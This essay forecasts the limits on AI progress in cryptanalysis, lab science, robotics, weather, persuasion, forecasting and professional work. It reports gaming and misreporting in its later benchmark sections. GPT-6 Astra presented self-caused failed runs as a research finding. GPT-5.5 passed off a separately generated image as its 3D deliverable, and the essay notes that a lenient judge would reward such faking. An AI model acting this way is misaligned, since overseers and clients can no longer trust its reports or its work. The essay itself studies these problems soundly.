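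Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and nobody had yet deployed it. The attack effectively halved its key strength. For example, halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 cuts the work of breaking it by a factor of 2^64, or about 18 billion billion.

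The model's search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. If prices fall fivefold a year, a similar search would cost about $4,000 by mid-2028. Cost is therefore unlikely to limit this skill for long.

### Do the flaws run out?

A program contains a finite number of flaws, so if defenders find and fix them, even a perfect hacker will eventually find nothing. Results from curl, a widely used program library and one of the most heavily audited in the world, support this view. Its maintainers had reportedly already searched it with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw, plus four false alarms. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite security researchers but said it had found no entirely new class of flaw.

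There are also good reasons to doubt that the supply of dangerous flaws is nearly exhausted. Mythos Preview found subtle bugs that had survived for years in heavily tested software, and HAWK's weakness went unnoticed through two years of scrutiny. Two companies that used Mythos Preview noted that it could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. Whether a flaw is dangerous therefore depends partly on the attacker's skill, so a better model can increase the supply even if no one writes new code.

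Forecasters can estimate how many flaws remain by comparing two independent searches:

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

If one tool finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 50. The tools have found 46 between them, so about four remain. This estimate is usually too low, because two AI tools tend to miss the same kinds of flaw. A large overlap is encouraging only if the tools work in different ways.

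New code also introduces new flaws. Suppose programmers add 100 flaws to a system each year, and defenders then remove half of all those present. The number left after each year's search settles at 100. If better AI lets defenders remove 90%, it settles at about 11. Flaws become scarce but never disappear, and many devices will keep running old software long after a fix is available.

The supply of findable flaws is thus a plausible task ceiling for hacking a particular well-maintained program, but a poor one for hacking in general. In major browsers, operating systems and other software whose owners search it constantly, this supply is the most likely limit on progress, probably starting between 2027 and 2029. Neglected software could offer easy targets well into the 2030s. To test the forecast, defenders could run each new model on code that its predecessor has already searched, giving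 both models the same budget. If successive models keep finding many serious flaws in that code, the ceiling is still far away.

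## Laboratory science, robots and weather forecasting: skills tied to the physical world

A computer can check a proof inside a data centre, but researchers have to try a new medicine on cells, animals and eventually people. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked how much extra intelligence helps when so much depends on the outside world. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, covers the five limits he identified:

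| Limit | How it works | What it holds back most |
|---|---|---|
| Slow experiments | Cells, animals and materials take time to react | Laboratory science |
| Missing data | Nobody has recorded what a model needs to learn from | Robots |
| Unpredictability | Small errors grow until a forecast is worthless | Weather forecasting |
| Human rules | Regulators and patients have to agree to a trial | New medicines |
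| Physical law | Some results are impossible for anyone | Few capabilities so far |

Amodei nevertheless thought AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, partly because a cleverer researcher can get around some of the limits by designing better experiments.

Critics disagree with Amodei in opposite directions. Some say his argument assumes AI will be only two or three times as smart as the smartest person, when a much smarter system might need far fewer experiments. Others reply that nobody gets good at most jobs without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *the engineer as magus*, objects to the idea of genius as a service available on demand, and thinks Amodei confuses artifice with intelligence.

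The first two groups disagree mostly about how many experiments a smarter researcher could skip. That number probably varies widely between fields, so a forecaster should estimate it separately for each field.

### What happens when thinking becomes free

Suppose thinking takes up 30% of a research project and physical work takes up the rest. The formula for the whole project's speed is:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

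Here p is the share of a project's time spent on thinking, and s is how many times faster AI makes the thinking. If p is 30% and AI reduces thinking time to zero, the project still takes 70% as long as before, so it runs only about 1.4 times as fast.

Most of that gain comes early. Making the thinking ten times as fast gives a speed-up of 1.37, and reducing thinking time to zero would add only another 4%. AI's skill at planning experiments could keep doubling for years after that with little effect on the laboratory's speed, unless the better plans also reduced the amount of physical work.

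Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) estimates the effect for real fields, using 207,000 research sessions and an economic model. According to Radar Digital, output in the model would rise 1.41-fold in chemistry and 2.02-fold in statistics if scientists widely adopted today's AI. If AI took over everything except the physical work, output would rise 15- to 16-fold in mathematics, statistics and computing, but only 3- to 4-fold in biology, chemistry and materials science, where researchers spend about 40% of their time on physical tasks.

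The simple formula gives only a 2.5-fold speedup for a field with 40% physical work. Anthropic's higher figure would make sense if plentiful AI reasoning can replace some experiments, for example by ruling out bad ideas before anyone tests them. All these figures are projections, and they don't fully include the cost of equipment and materials or allow for differences in the quality of hypotheses.

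### More ideas than anyone can test

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this bottleneck by surveying 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. They said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years. Of the scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. Codreanu explains in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) that checking can mean reviewing code or a proof in computer science or mathematics, but laboratory testing in the life sciences. In physical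 fields, checking a model's answer often means running the experiment.

The survey relied on online panels, so it may include too many frequent users of AI, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. Discoveries can also keep speeding up while the backlog grows. Suppose a laboratory can run 50 experiments a year and one hypothesis in ten is right (invented figures). If AI triples the number of hypotheses without improving them, the laboratory still makes five discoveries a year and its backlog grows. If AI also helps it choose hypotheses that are right one time in five, it makes ten discoveries a year from the same 50 experiments, with the same backlog.

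It is unclear whether AI can choose that well. Codreanu and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the hypotheses, and about half of the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. A laboratory that picks safe questions will be right more often but may learn less each time. Scientists also don't yet use AI much for this kind of choice. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT.

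### Automated laboratories and helped novices

Automated laboratories could speed up the physical work too. If the thinking took no time and robots tripled the speed of the remaining 70% of the example project, the whole project would run 4.3 times as fast. But robots can't make cells divide faster. If half of the physical time is spent waiting for processes like this, the project would run only 2.1 times as fast.

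An automated laboratory helps most when researchers want to try thousands of variations at once, and much less when each experiment depends on the result of the last. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds AI research tools, told Hall that today's automated laboratories mostly handle some chemistry experiments, that work with animals is much harder to automate, and that the laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

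AI might instead help more people do laboratory work by hand. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this with a randomised trial in the summer of 2025 (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on a series of biology tasks. Half could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other half only the internet.

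In the laboratory trial, 5.2% of the AI group finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group. AI made a much larger difference to computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on such tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Laboratory work also takes manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong, which are hard to learn from written advice. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

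The laboratory result is weaker evidence than it looks. Only nine people finished, so the data fit anything from AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to AI raising it 2.6-fold. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The models are also more than a year old, so the trial can't show how much current models would help, which matters for biological risk. It does show that a large gain on written tests can come with a small or undetectable gain in laboratory work.

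The time and capacity needed for experiments are already the main limit on progress in parts of biology and chemistry. They will probably become the main limit in most laboratory fields between 2027 and 2030, as AI reasoning gets cheaper. This forecast is wrong if, by 2031, laboratory scientists produce confirmed results at more than four times the 2025 rate without running many more experiments. That speedup would exceed even Anthropic's estimate for AI that does all the non-physical work.

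### Why robots have so little to learn from

Language models learned from text that people had written for other reasons, but people had no similar reason to record how their hands move. A robot has to learn which command to send to its motors, given what its cameras show. Online videos of people cooking and folding clothes don't show how hard a person grips, and a human hand doesn't move like a robot's two-fingered claw.

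Developers therefore often pay people to steer robots through tasks, so an hour of data takes at least an hour of somebody's time. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) describes a model trained on up to 20,000 hours of real robot data. Collecting data without robots is easier, and for *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), people recorded more than 100,000 hours of movements with handheld devices. The largest collections are videos of people at work. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) reports that Dyna-2 was trained on a million hours of such videos.

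More data clearly helps. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) compares models trained on four amounts of data and tested on unfamiliar tasks:

| Training data | Success rate | Gain per doubling of data |
|---|---|---|
| 300 hours | 17.1% | |
| 1,200 hours | 22.6% | 2.8 points |
| 5,000 hours | 27.3% | 2.3 points |
| 30,000 hours | 44.1% | 6.5 points |

The gains show no sign of levelling off, but the researchers didn't hold computation constant, so some of the improvement may come from longer training. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) reports a smaller experiment with a fixed computing budget, in which real robots' success on unfamiliar tasks rose steadily with the logarithm of the amount of data, from 200 hours to 3,000.

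As a rough extrapolation, if success keeps rising by 6.5 points per doubling, the GE-Act model will need about 4 million hours to reach 90%. At the average rate over the whole table, 4.1 points per doubling, it will need about 75 million. The trend can't stay linear all the way to 100%, so the true figure could be higher, though better methods could lower it.

At $50 an hour for the operator and the robot (an invented price), 4 million hours would cost $200 million and 75 million would cost about $3.8 billion. Anthropic spent more than that on computation in a single quarter of 2026. The shortage of robot data therefore differs from the shortage of text, because developers can buy as much robot data as they need. But they have to hire and equip thousands of people and wait for them to collect it.

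### Substitutes for robot data

Videos of people could make robots cheaper to train. In *EgoScale* (2026), robots improved steadily as the researchers increased first-person video from 1,000 hours to 20,000. But in *UniWAM* (2026), which mixed human video with robot data, the video began to help only once the training data reached 1,000 hours.

Data from one robot can also help another. For the second robot in *GE-Act 2.0*, six groups of skills had less than two hours of data each. The robot always failed at five of these with the smallest training set, but succeeded at least sometimes at all five with the largest.

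Data on varied settings and precise tasks may be harder to collect than more hours of data. A robot learns less about other kitchens from a thousand hours in one kitchen than from ten hours in each of a hundred. Precise work also needs its own data. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) argues that breadth and precision are largely separate, so a robot can handle new objects well and still lack the accuracy to fit a plug into a socket.

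Robots can train much faster in simulation than in the real world. A thousand simulated robots running at ten times normal speed would collect a million hours of practice in 100 hours. The computer can score every attempt, and no hardware breaks. Developers can also vary the friction, weight and lighting at random, so that the robot learns to cope with conditions the simulator gets slightly wrong.

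Simulation works best when the physics is easy to model, as in walking on firm ground. Cloth, liquids and soft food are much harder to simulate, and household chores involve all three. In Stanford HAI's 2026 figures, robots had a success rate of 89.4% in simulation and 12% on real household tasks. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so they don't measure how much performance drops between simulation and the real world, but they do show that success in simulation is a poor guide to usefulness at home.

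Chores also tend to need several successes in a row, so small error rates compound, as they do for software agents. A robot that unloads each plate correctly 95% of the time would have only a 21% chance of unloading 30 plates without a mistake.

The shortage could end suddenly. If a company sold 100,000 robots and each worked 1,000 hours a year, they would collect 100 million hours of data a year, more than the higher estimate above. But customers won't buy robots that fail most of the time, so developers first have to pay for enough data to make them useful. Factories and warehouses are the most likely places to start, because the same few tasks recur and engineers can arrange the space to suit the robot.

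A lack of varied, precise movement data is therefore the main limit on household robots, and will probably remain so until some time between 2030 and 2035. This forecast is too pessimistic if, before 2029, a robot can handle unfamiliar chores in new homes with 90% success and no remote operator. If success on unfamiliar tasks levels off as developers go from 30,000 hours of varied data to 300,000, something other than data is holding robots back.

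### How chaos limits a weather forecast

Weather forecasters have decades of data and find out within days whether they were right. Their main long-term limit is chaos, which makes small errors in the starting measurements grow. If errors double at a steady rate, the useful range of a forecast is:

range = d × log2(E / e)

Here e is the starting error, d is the time it takes to double, and E is the error at which the forecast is no better than the average for the season. In 1966 Charney and colleagues found a doubling time of five days in an early computer model. Scientists used this to estimate a limit of about two weeks, as Vonich and Hakim (2025) explain in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. In the formula, a two-week range corresponds to a starting error about one-seventh of E.

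With a steady doubling time, halving the starting error would always add another five days, so there would be no fixed ceiling. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued, more pessimistically, that the smallest errors grow fastest, which became known as the butterfly effect. Suppose the first halving of the error adds four days to the forecast, the next adds two, the next adds one, and so on. However often forecasters halve the error, they will gain less than eight days in total. If the atmosphere behaves like this, the limit is a true task ceiling.

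Later estimates raised the limit slightly. Vonich and Hakim cite simulations in which errors stopped growing after 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics, because by then the forecast was no better than chance. Averaging many forecasts can extend some skill to about 23 days, but only for broad patterns.

### A month-long forecast made afterwards

Vonich and Hakim tested the limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast, using GraphCast, a machine-learned weather model from Google DeepMind. They ran the model forward from the recorded state of the atmosphere on a date in 2020 and compared its forecast with the weather that followed. They then calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, made those changes and ran the model again, repeating the process many times.

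The method worked for all 732 starting times and reduced the ten-day error by an average of 86%. In a longer version of the test, forecasts had practical skill for 27.5 days, which by the usual standard means that predicted departures from normal weather had a correlation of at least 0.6 with the real ones.

The researchers used the later weather to choose the starting state, but a real forecaster would have to find that state in advance. The corrections to the starting state were about as large as the usual errors in measuring the atmosphere, so present measurements can't distinguish the right state from a vast number of similar ones. When the researchers applied the average correction to every date, which a forecaster could do in advance, the forecast error fell by only 1% to 2%.

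The changes may also have compensated for faults in GraphCast itself. When Vonich and Hakim put the corrected starting states into another model, Pangu-Weather, the error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Part of this difference has technical causes, such as Pangu-Weather's finer grid, but much of the improvement probably applies only to GraphCast.

A deeper objection is that machine-learned models may lack the butterfly effect. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports tests of four recent AI weather models, all of which had trouble reproducing the rapid early growth of very small errors. GraphCast shows the same weakness, and its grid squares are about 110 kilometres wide, too coarse to represent a thunderstorm. This error growth is supposed to limit how far ahead weather can be forecast, so leaving it out would help explain why a model's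 forecasts can extend past that limit.

Vonich and Hakim reply that they compared their forecasts with the real atmosphere, where any butterfly effect was fully present. They adjusted only two snapshots of the weather and matched 128 later ones, which would be hard to do if the large-scale weather were unpredictable after two weeks. The corrections also made physical sense, because on average they strengthened the tropical circulation, which other evidence suggests the original data understate.

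The reply is a good reason to doubt that two weeks is a firm limit on forecasting large weather patterns. It is weaker evidence that anyone will make useful forecasts for a particular day a month ahead, because those would need measurements nobody can yet make.

### How much room is left

Hurricane forecasts are still improving quickly. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's latest model are, on average, as good as the two-day forecasts from earlier models. Weather forecasts in general have taken about ten years to improve by that much.

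In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), Michael Lowry compares DeepMind's model with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and did about as well on their strength. The size of the lead is uncertain because part of a single season includes few storms. Five days is well short of the two-week limit that chaos places on forecasts, so there is plenty of room for further gains.

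For everyday weather in the middle latitudes, useful forecasts now reach about ten days. Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate by Zhang and colleagues that a tenfold cut in the error in a forecast's starting conditions would extend this to about 15 days. Each halving of the error would add about a day and a half. Forecasters would need 50 years to gain those five days at the old pace of a day per decade, or about 15 years if AI helps them gain a day every three years.

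Chaos will probably become the main limit on daily forecasts of large weather patterns between 2035 and 2050. Until then, the main limits are errors in the models and how accurately satellites, balloons and other instruments measure the current atmosphere. For individual thunderstorms, chaos limits how far ahead forecasts can reach much more tightly, often to within hours.

A year of real-time forecasts could refute this by predicting large-scale weather 20 days ahead with a correlation of at least 0.6, which would show that the ceiling is much higher than the classical limit. If week-long forecasts stop improving by 2032 despite better instruments and models, the ceiling is probably lower than that limit.

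## Persuasion, prediction and professional work: skills measured against people

Researchers have to ask viewers, voters or clients to judge the quality of an argument, a floor plan or a research plan, because instruments can't measure it as they can the accuracy of a weather forecast. The limit on how far anyone can fool or persuade people and the cost of collecting reliable judgements therefore matter more for these skills than for others.

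### Images that pass for photographs

Testing whether people can tell AI images from real ones has an unusually clear ceiling, because people who can't tell the difference would still be right 50% of the time by guessing. US adults identified images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time (Emberson and Das, 2026, *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*).

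If people recognise a share k of the images and guess the rest, then:

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2

At 71% accuracy, k is 42%, and at 54% accuracy, it is 8%. Once k reaches zero, a better image model can't improve on the result. Accuracy could fall below 50% if AI images looked more like typical photographs than real photographs do, but viewers who noticed this could reverse their answers and be right more than half the time.

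The ceiling applies to fooling an unaided viewer, which is only one part of making images. Image models can still get better at following long instructions, keeping a face the same across 20 pictures, and drawing a machine whose parts would fit together. A forecaster who tracked only the detection score would miss these improvements.

The score also depends heavily on the choice of pictures. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues) reports 62% accuracy across about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 people, with the best results on portraits and much worse ones on landscapes. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people averaged 54%, but Pavão had deliberately chosen difficult images. Comparing old and new models is therefore more informative than comparing one study's average with another's.

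The task ceiling limits progress on still images that people look at casually, and image models will probably have reached it between 2025 and 2027. This estimate is wrong if ordinary viewers score above 60% at telling real images from a random sample of images made by the leading models of 2028.

### How far one conversation can move someone

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, run between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models for an average of nine minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

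In the average condition, a conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's side. The researchers tested several ways to increase that:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training computation | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one of equal size | 3.5 |
| Choosing among possible replies with a model that predicts persuasion, in open-weight models | 2.3 |
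| The same method in leading companies' models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

Each extra 1.6 points takes ten times as much computation as the last, so if training computation grows fourfold a year, size alone adds about one point a year. The researchers found no reliable effect of size among the models that companies had already trained to hold conversations, but these models differ in other ways too, which could hide a modest effect.

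The best combination of methods would shift people's views by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who disagreed at the start. Raising the effect from 9.4 to 15.9 points by increasing model size alone would take about 12,000 times as much computation. Developers can therefore increase persuasion far more by changing how they train and instruct a model than by making it larger.

These methods may also stop producing gains. Choosing among replies raised a small open-weight model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o, but leading models gained little. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a leading model's replies may be too similar for the choice to matter much. If so, the small gain reflects a limit of this method and is weaker evidence of a limit on how persuasive models can become.

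The most persuasive models all made many checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. The best combination made 22 claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate, while the average was under six claims, with 16% inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but not more persuasive. If the quantity of information is what persuades people, persuasion is limited by how much they can take in, and nobody can take in 200 claims in nine minutes.

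### Long relationships, personal data and volume

An assistant that someone talks to every day for years could have much more influence than a stranger with a better argument, so a single conversation may be the wrong thing to measure. In the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. If each conversation adds 10 points and 40% of the total remains a month later, monthly conversations would build up to about 17 points and weekly ones to about 52. Repeated arguments lose their novelty, so the effect must stop building up this way well before it reaches 52 points, but the calculation suggests that the frequency of conversations could matter more than the force of each one.

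The small effect of personal information also offers only limited reassurance. The models had at most a participant's starting opinion, a short explanation of it and nine facts such as age and party. A year of private messages could reveal whom someone trusts and when they are open to changing their mind, but the models had nothing like that. The experiments are good evidence that simple demographic targeting adds little to persuasion, but they barely test an assistant with a long memory.

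Persuading people in large numbers also requires getting them to listen. The participants were paid, although they could leave after two exchanges. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would sustain such demanding conversations in ordinary life, and call this perhaps the most important constraint on AI persuasion.

Suppose a campaign contacts a million people (the response rates here are invented). If 1% stay for a conversation that moves them 10 points, the average shift across the million is 0.1 points. If 20% read a 200-word message, which had an effect of about 7 points in the first experiment, the average shift is 1.4 points, 14 times as much. A company whose assistant people already use every day doesn't have this difficulty getting their attention.

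Human attention and resistance to persuasion are therefore the most likely limits, and the persuasive effect of a single conversation will probably level off between 2027 and 2030. Total influence could keep growing for longer as people spend more time with AI. Repeating the British experiments could test the forecast for single conversations. If larger models add a point a year to the effect of the best combination in 2025, it will reach about 21 points in 2030. An average effect above 25 points by then would mean the limit is much further away.

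### Prediction and the uncertainty nobody can remove

Forecasters of elections, wars and prices face a ceiling because some of what will happen is not yet settled, or depends on facts nobody can learn in time. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of:

(p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. If an event has a true probability q, the expected score is:

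q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster controls only the second part. The table shows the expected score for events that happen 70% of the time:

| Forecast | Unavoidable part | Forecaster's error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

If events have a 70% chance of happening given the available information, no forecaster using only that information can average a Brier score below 0.21 (lower is better), however intelligent it is. An overconfident forecaster who says 90% does no better on average than one who says 50%.

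More information can lower the floor. If a company's board is about to vote on a merger and the public evidence puts the odds at 50%, the best possible score is 0.25. Someone who has spoken to the directors might be able to put the odds accurately at 90% in some such cases and 10% in the others, which lowers the floor to 0.09. AI can make similar gains by reading far more than any person, but only where somebody has written down the relevant facts.

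AI was close to the best human forecasters even before the models of 2026. On ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the best model scored 0.101 in October 2025, while superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accuracy, scored 0.081 (lower is better). The gap of 0.02 equals the penalty for being 14 percentage points away from the true probability on every question. Using a trend line, the institute projected that AI would catch up in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. AI could plausibly have caught up by now, given how much models have improved, but a trend line can't confirm it.

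An AI that matches superforecasters could still improve, because their score includes their own mistakes as well as unavoidable error. Nobody knows the proportions. The last improvements will also be hard to detect. A tester needs about 320 independent questions to distinguish a forecaster who says 60% from one who correctly says 70%. Real questions often share a cause, such as one election that settles dozens of them, so a real test needs more.

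Slow feedback also limits how well models can learn to forecast the distant future. A model can practise on thousands of questions that resolve within a week, but a ten-year forecast takes ten years to score. Developers can test a model on past events instead, provided it hasn't read how they turned out.

For questions that resolve within a few months, irreducible uncertainty will probably become the main limit on AI forecasting between 2027 and 2030. Successive models would then get nearly equal scores on the same fresh questions. If each new generation still clearly beats the one before in 2031, with the same information and enough questions to rule out luck, that limit is further away than predicted here. For questions about the next decade, slow feedback is already the main limit and will probably remain so into the 2030s. This would be refuted if a method trained only on short-range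 questions beat the best human forecasters on questions that take five years or more to resolve.

### From 2.5% to 41.3% of freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, including ring designs, floor plans and animated advertisements. Each project comes with the client's brief, input files and the work a paid professional delivered. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which they rate the agent's work at least as good. The earlier scores below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the last two rows come from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2.

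| Agent | Projects at or above the professional's standard |
|---|---|
| Best at the index's release, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% |

Covering the first result in *We Have WFH at Home*, Landymore called the agents "embarrassingly terrible" at remote work. That was fair to the models of 2025, but a score near zero doesn't show that they had plateaued. A test can be too hard to show improvement, just as it can be too easy. An agent that goes from doing a tenth of each project well to doing half of it well may still deliver nothing a client would accept.

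When scores are close to zero, the odds of success (the share of projects that succeed divided by the share that fail) show progress more clearly. The rise from 2.5% to 4.2% was less than two percentage points, but it increased the odds 1.7-fold. By November 2026 the odds had risen 27-fold overall, doubling about every 2.7 months. If that pace continued, the score would pass 80% in mid-2027.

Part of the rise comes from better testing conditions. The Center for AI Safety now gives agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticises each draft. It also set Fable 5's budget at $150 per project, compared with $50 for most models, because its tokens cost more. These changes make new scores harder to compare with old ones, but users can give agents the same help.

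Matching human ability would also take less than a perfect score. If judges called a fifth of comparisons a tie (an invented figure), a professional compared with an equally skilled professional would win 40% and tie 20%, for a score of 60%. Fable 5.2, at 41.3%, may therefore be closer to the professionals than it appears.

Agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, so forecasters can't extend METR's time horizons to this work. Agents still couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

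### Why no model met Epoch AI's standard

In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing a graphic, planning an experiment and writing a short research report. The models each had their own workspace and Google account, and about the same background information as a new employee (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got one attempt at each task and no human help.

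The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the marking criteria on average, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Yet Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of its runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. When Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models, including Fable 5.2, none met the employee standard, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

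These results are compatible with the rise in the Remote Labor Index, partly because 11 tasks is a small sample. If GPT-6 Astra had a 21% chance of success on each task, as on freelance projects, it would fail all 11 about 7% of the time. Epoch AI had also removed a basic chart-making task, a step it now partly automates in its daily work, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. The tasks left in the test are therefore harder for AI than the one removed.

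The standards also differ, since the index counts successful projects while an employer needs nearly all of an employee's work to be good enough. One serious flaw can spoil a task, so small error rates compound across the marking criteria as they do across the steps of a long task.

Freelance projects are also more clearly defined than most office work. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* says reviewers had checked that the instructions and materials were complete. An employee often has to work out what the task is and which of many files matter. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test that spreads the information for each project over thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. Fable 5 had the best overall score on this test but met every criterion on only 3% of the 91 tasks, well below its 15.8% on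 the Remote Labor Index.

The remaining weaknesses are often in judgement. Epoch AI gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style for one graphic, but the model still produced a chart cluttered with too much information. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the newest models "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He finds that they still fall well behind people in parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors, which makes the weaknesses harder to describe.

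### The price of a trustworthy judgement

Weaknesses that are hard to describe are also hard to score, and therefore hard to train away. Developers would like AI to do the judging. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge for its index and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges on older models. On two newer models it was far too generous:

| Model | Human judges | Automatic judge |
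|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked models in nearly the right order, so it can help track progress. But it has the same weaknesses as the agents it grades. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, misshapen 3D model along with an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made separately with an image generator. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to catch this. Training agents with a judge that skips this step would reward them for faking pictures.

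Human judges are slower and more expensive than programs. If a specialist took an hour to assess a project and charged $100, marking a million training attempts would cost $100 million, while a program could mark a million short coding exercises for very little. Written criteria like FrontierCode's can reduce the cost, but they work best when someone can say in advance what good work looks like, which is also difficult in safety research.

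Progress on well-specified projects will probably stay fast until at least 2028. In open-ended professional work, the main limit will most likely be a shortage of trustworthy judgements, which could slow improvement between 2027 and 2031. The range is wide because the evidence covers only a year of very rapid change. In an earlier attempt to automate his own job, described in *How close is AI to taking my job?*, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho saw AI fail every task, but he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

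A fair test would give the leading models of 2028 a new set of tasks from several employers. The models would work without human help, and experienced staff would judge the results blind. If the models produce acceptable work as often as established employees do, including on tasks that call for judgement, the shortage did not hold them back. If scores on the Remote Labor Index are still below 60% then, the slowdown came sooner than expected and affected well-specified work too.

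## Combining the limits, and allowing for AI that does AI research

A capability usually faces several limits, and when each will take effect is uncertain. A forecaster can estimate the chance that each limit will have begun to slow the capability by the end of each year, then combine these estimates into a single forecast of the chance that at least one limit will have done so by then.

The invented figures below are for AI agents that carry out long tasks.

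| By the end of | Too little computation | Too little money | Too few reliable judgements | At least one, if independent | At least one, if fully linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% | 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2028 | 15% | 10% | 20% | 39% | 20% |
| 2029 | 30% | 20% | 30% | 61% | 30% |
| 2030 | 45% | 30% | 40% | 77% | 45% |
| 2031 | 55% | 40% | 50% | 87% | 55% |

If the limits are independent, the forecaster multiplies the chances of avoiding each one. For 2029 that gives 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7, or a 39% chance of no slowdown. If the limits are fully linked, the less likely ones never occur without the most likely one, so the combined chance of a slowdown equals the highest of the three individual chances.

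The central estimate is the date when the combined chance passes 50%, which is mid-2029 if the limits are independent and mid-2031 if they are fully linked. No single limit reaches 50% before 2031, so a forecaster who looks only at the most likely one could put the date two years too late.

### Limits that share a cause

Suppose three limits each have a 20% chance of slowing a capability by 2030. If they are independent, the chance that at least one slows it is 49%. If a single cause would trigger all three together, the chance is 20%. Treating linked limits as independent would therefore more than double the estimated chance of a slowdown here.

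Most real cases lie in between. For example, there might be a one-in-four chance of an investment slump, with each limit having a 65% chance of striking in a slump and a 5% chance otherwise. Each limit would still have a 20% chance overall, but the chance that none strikes would now be 65%.

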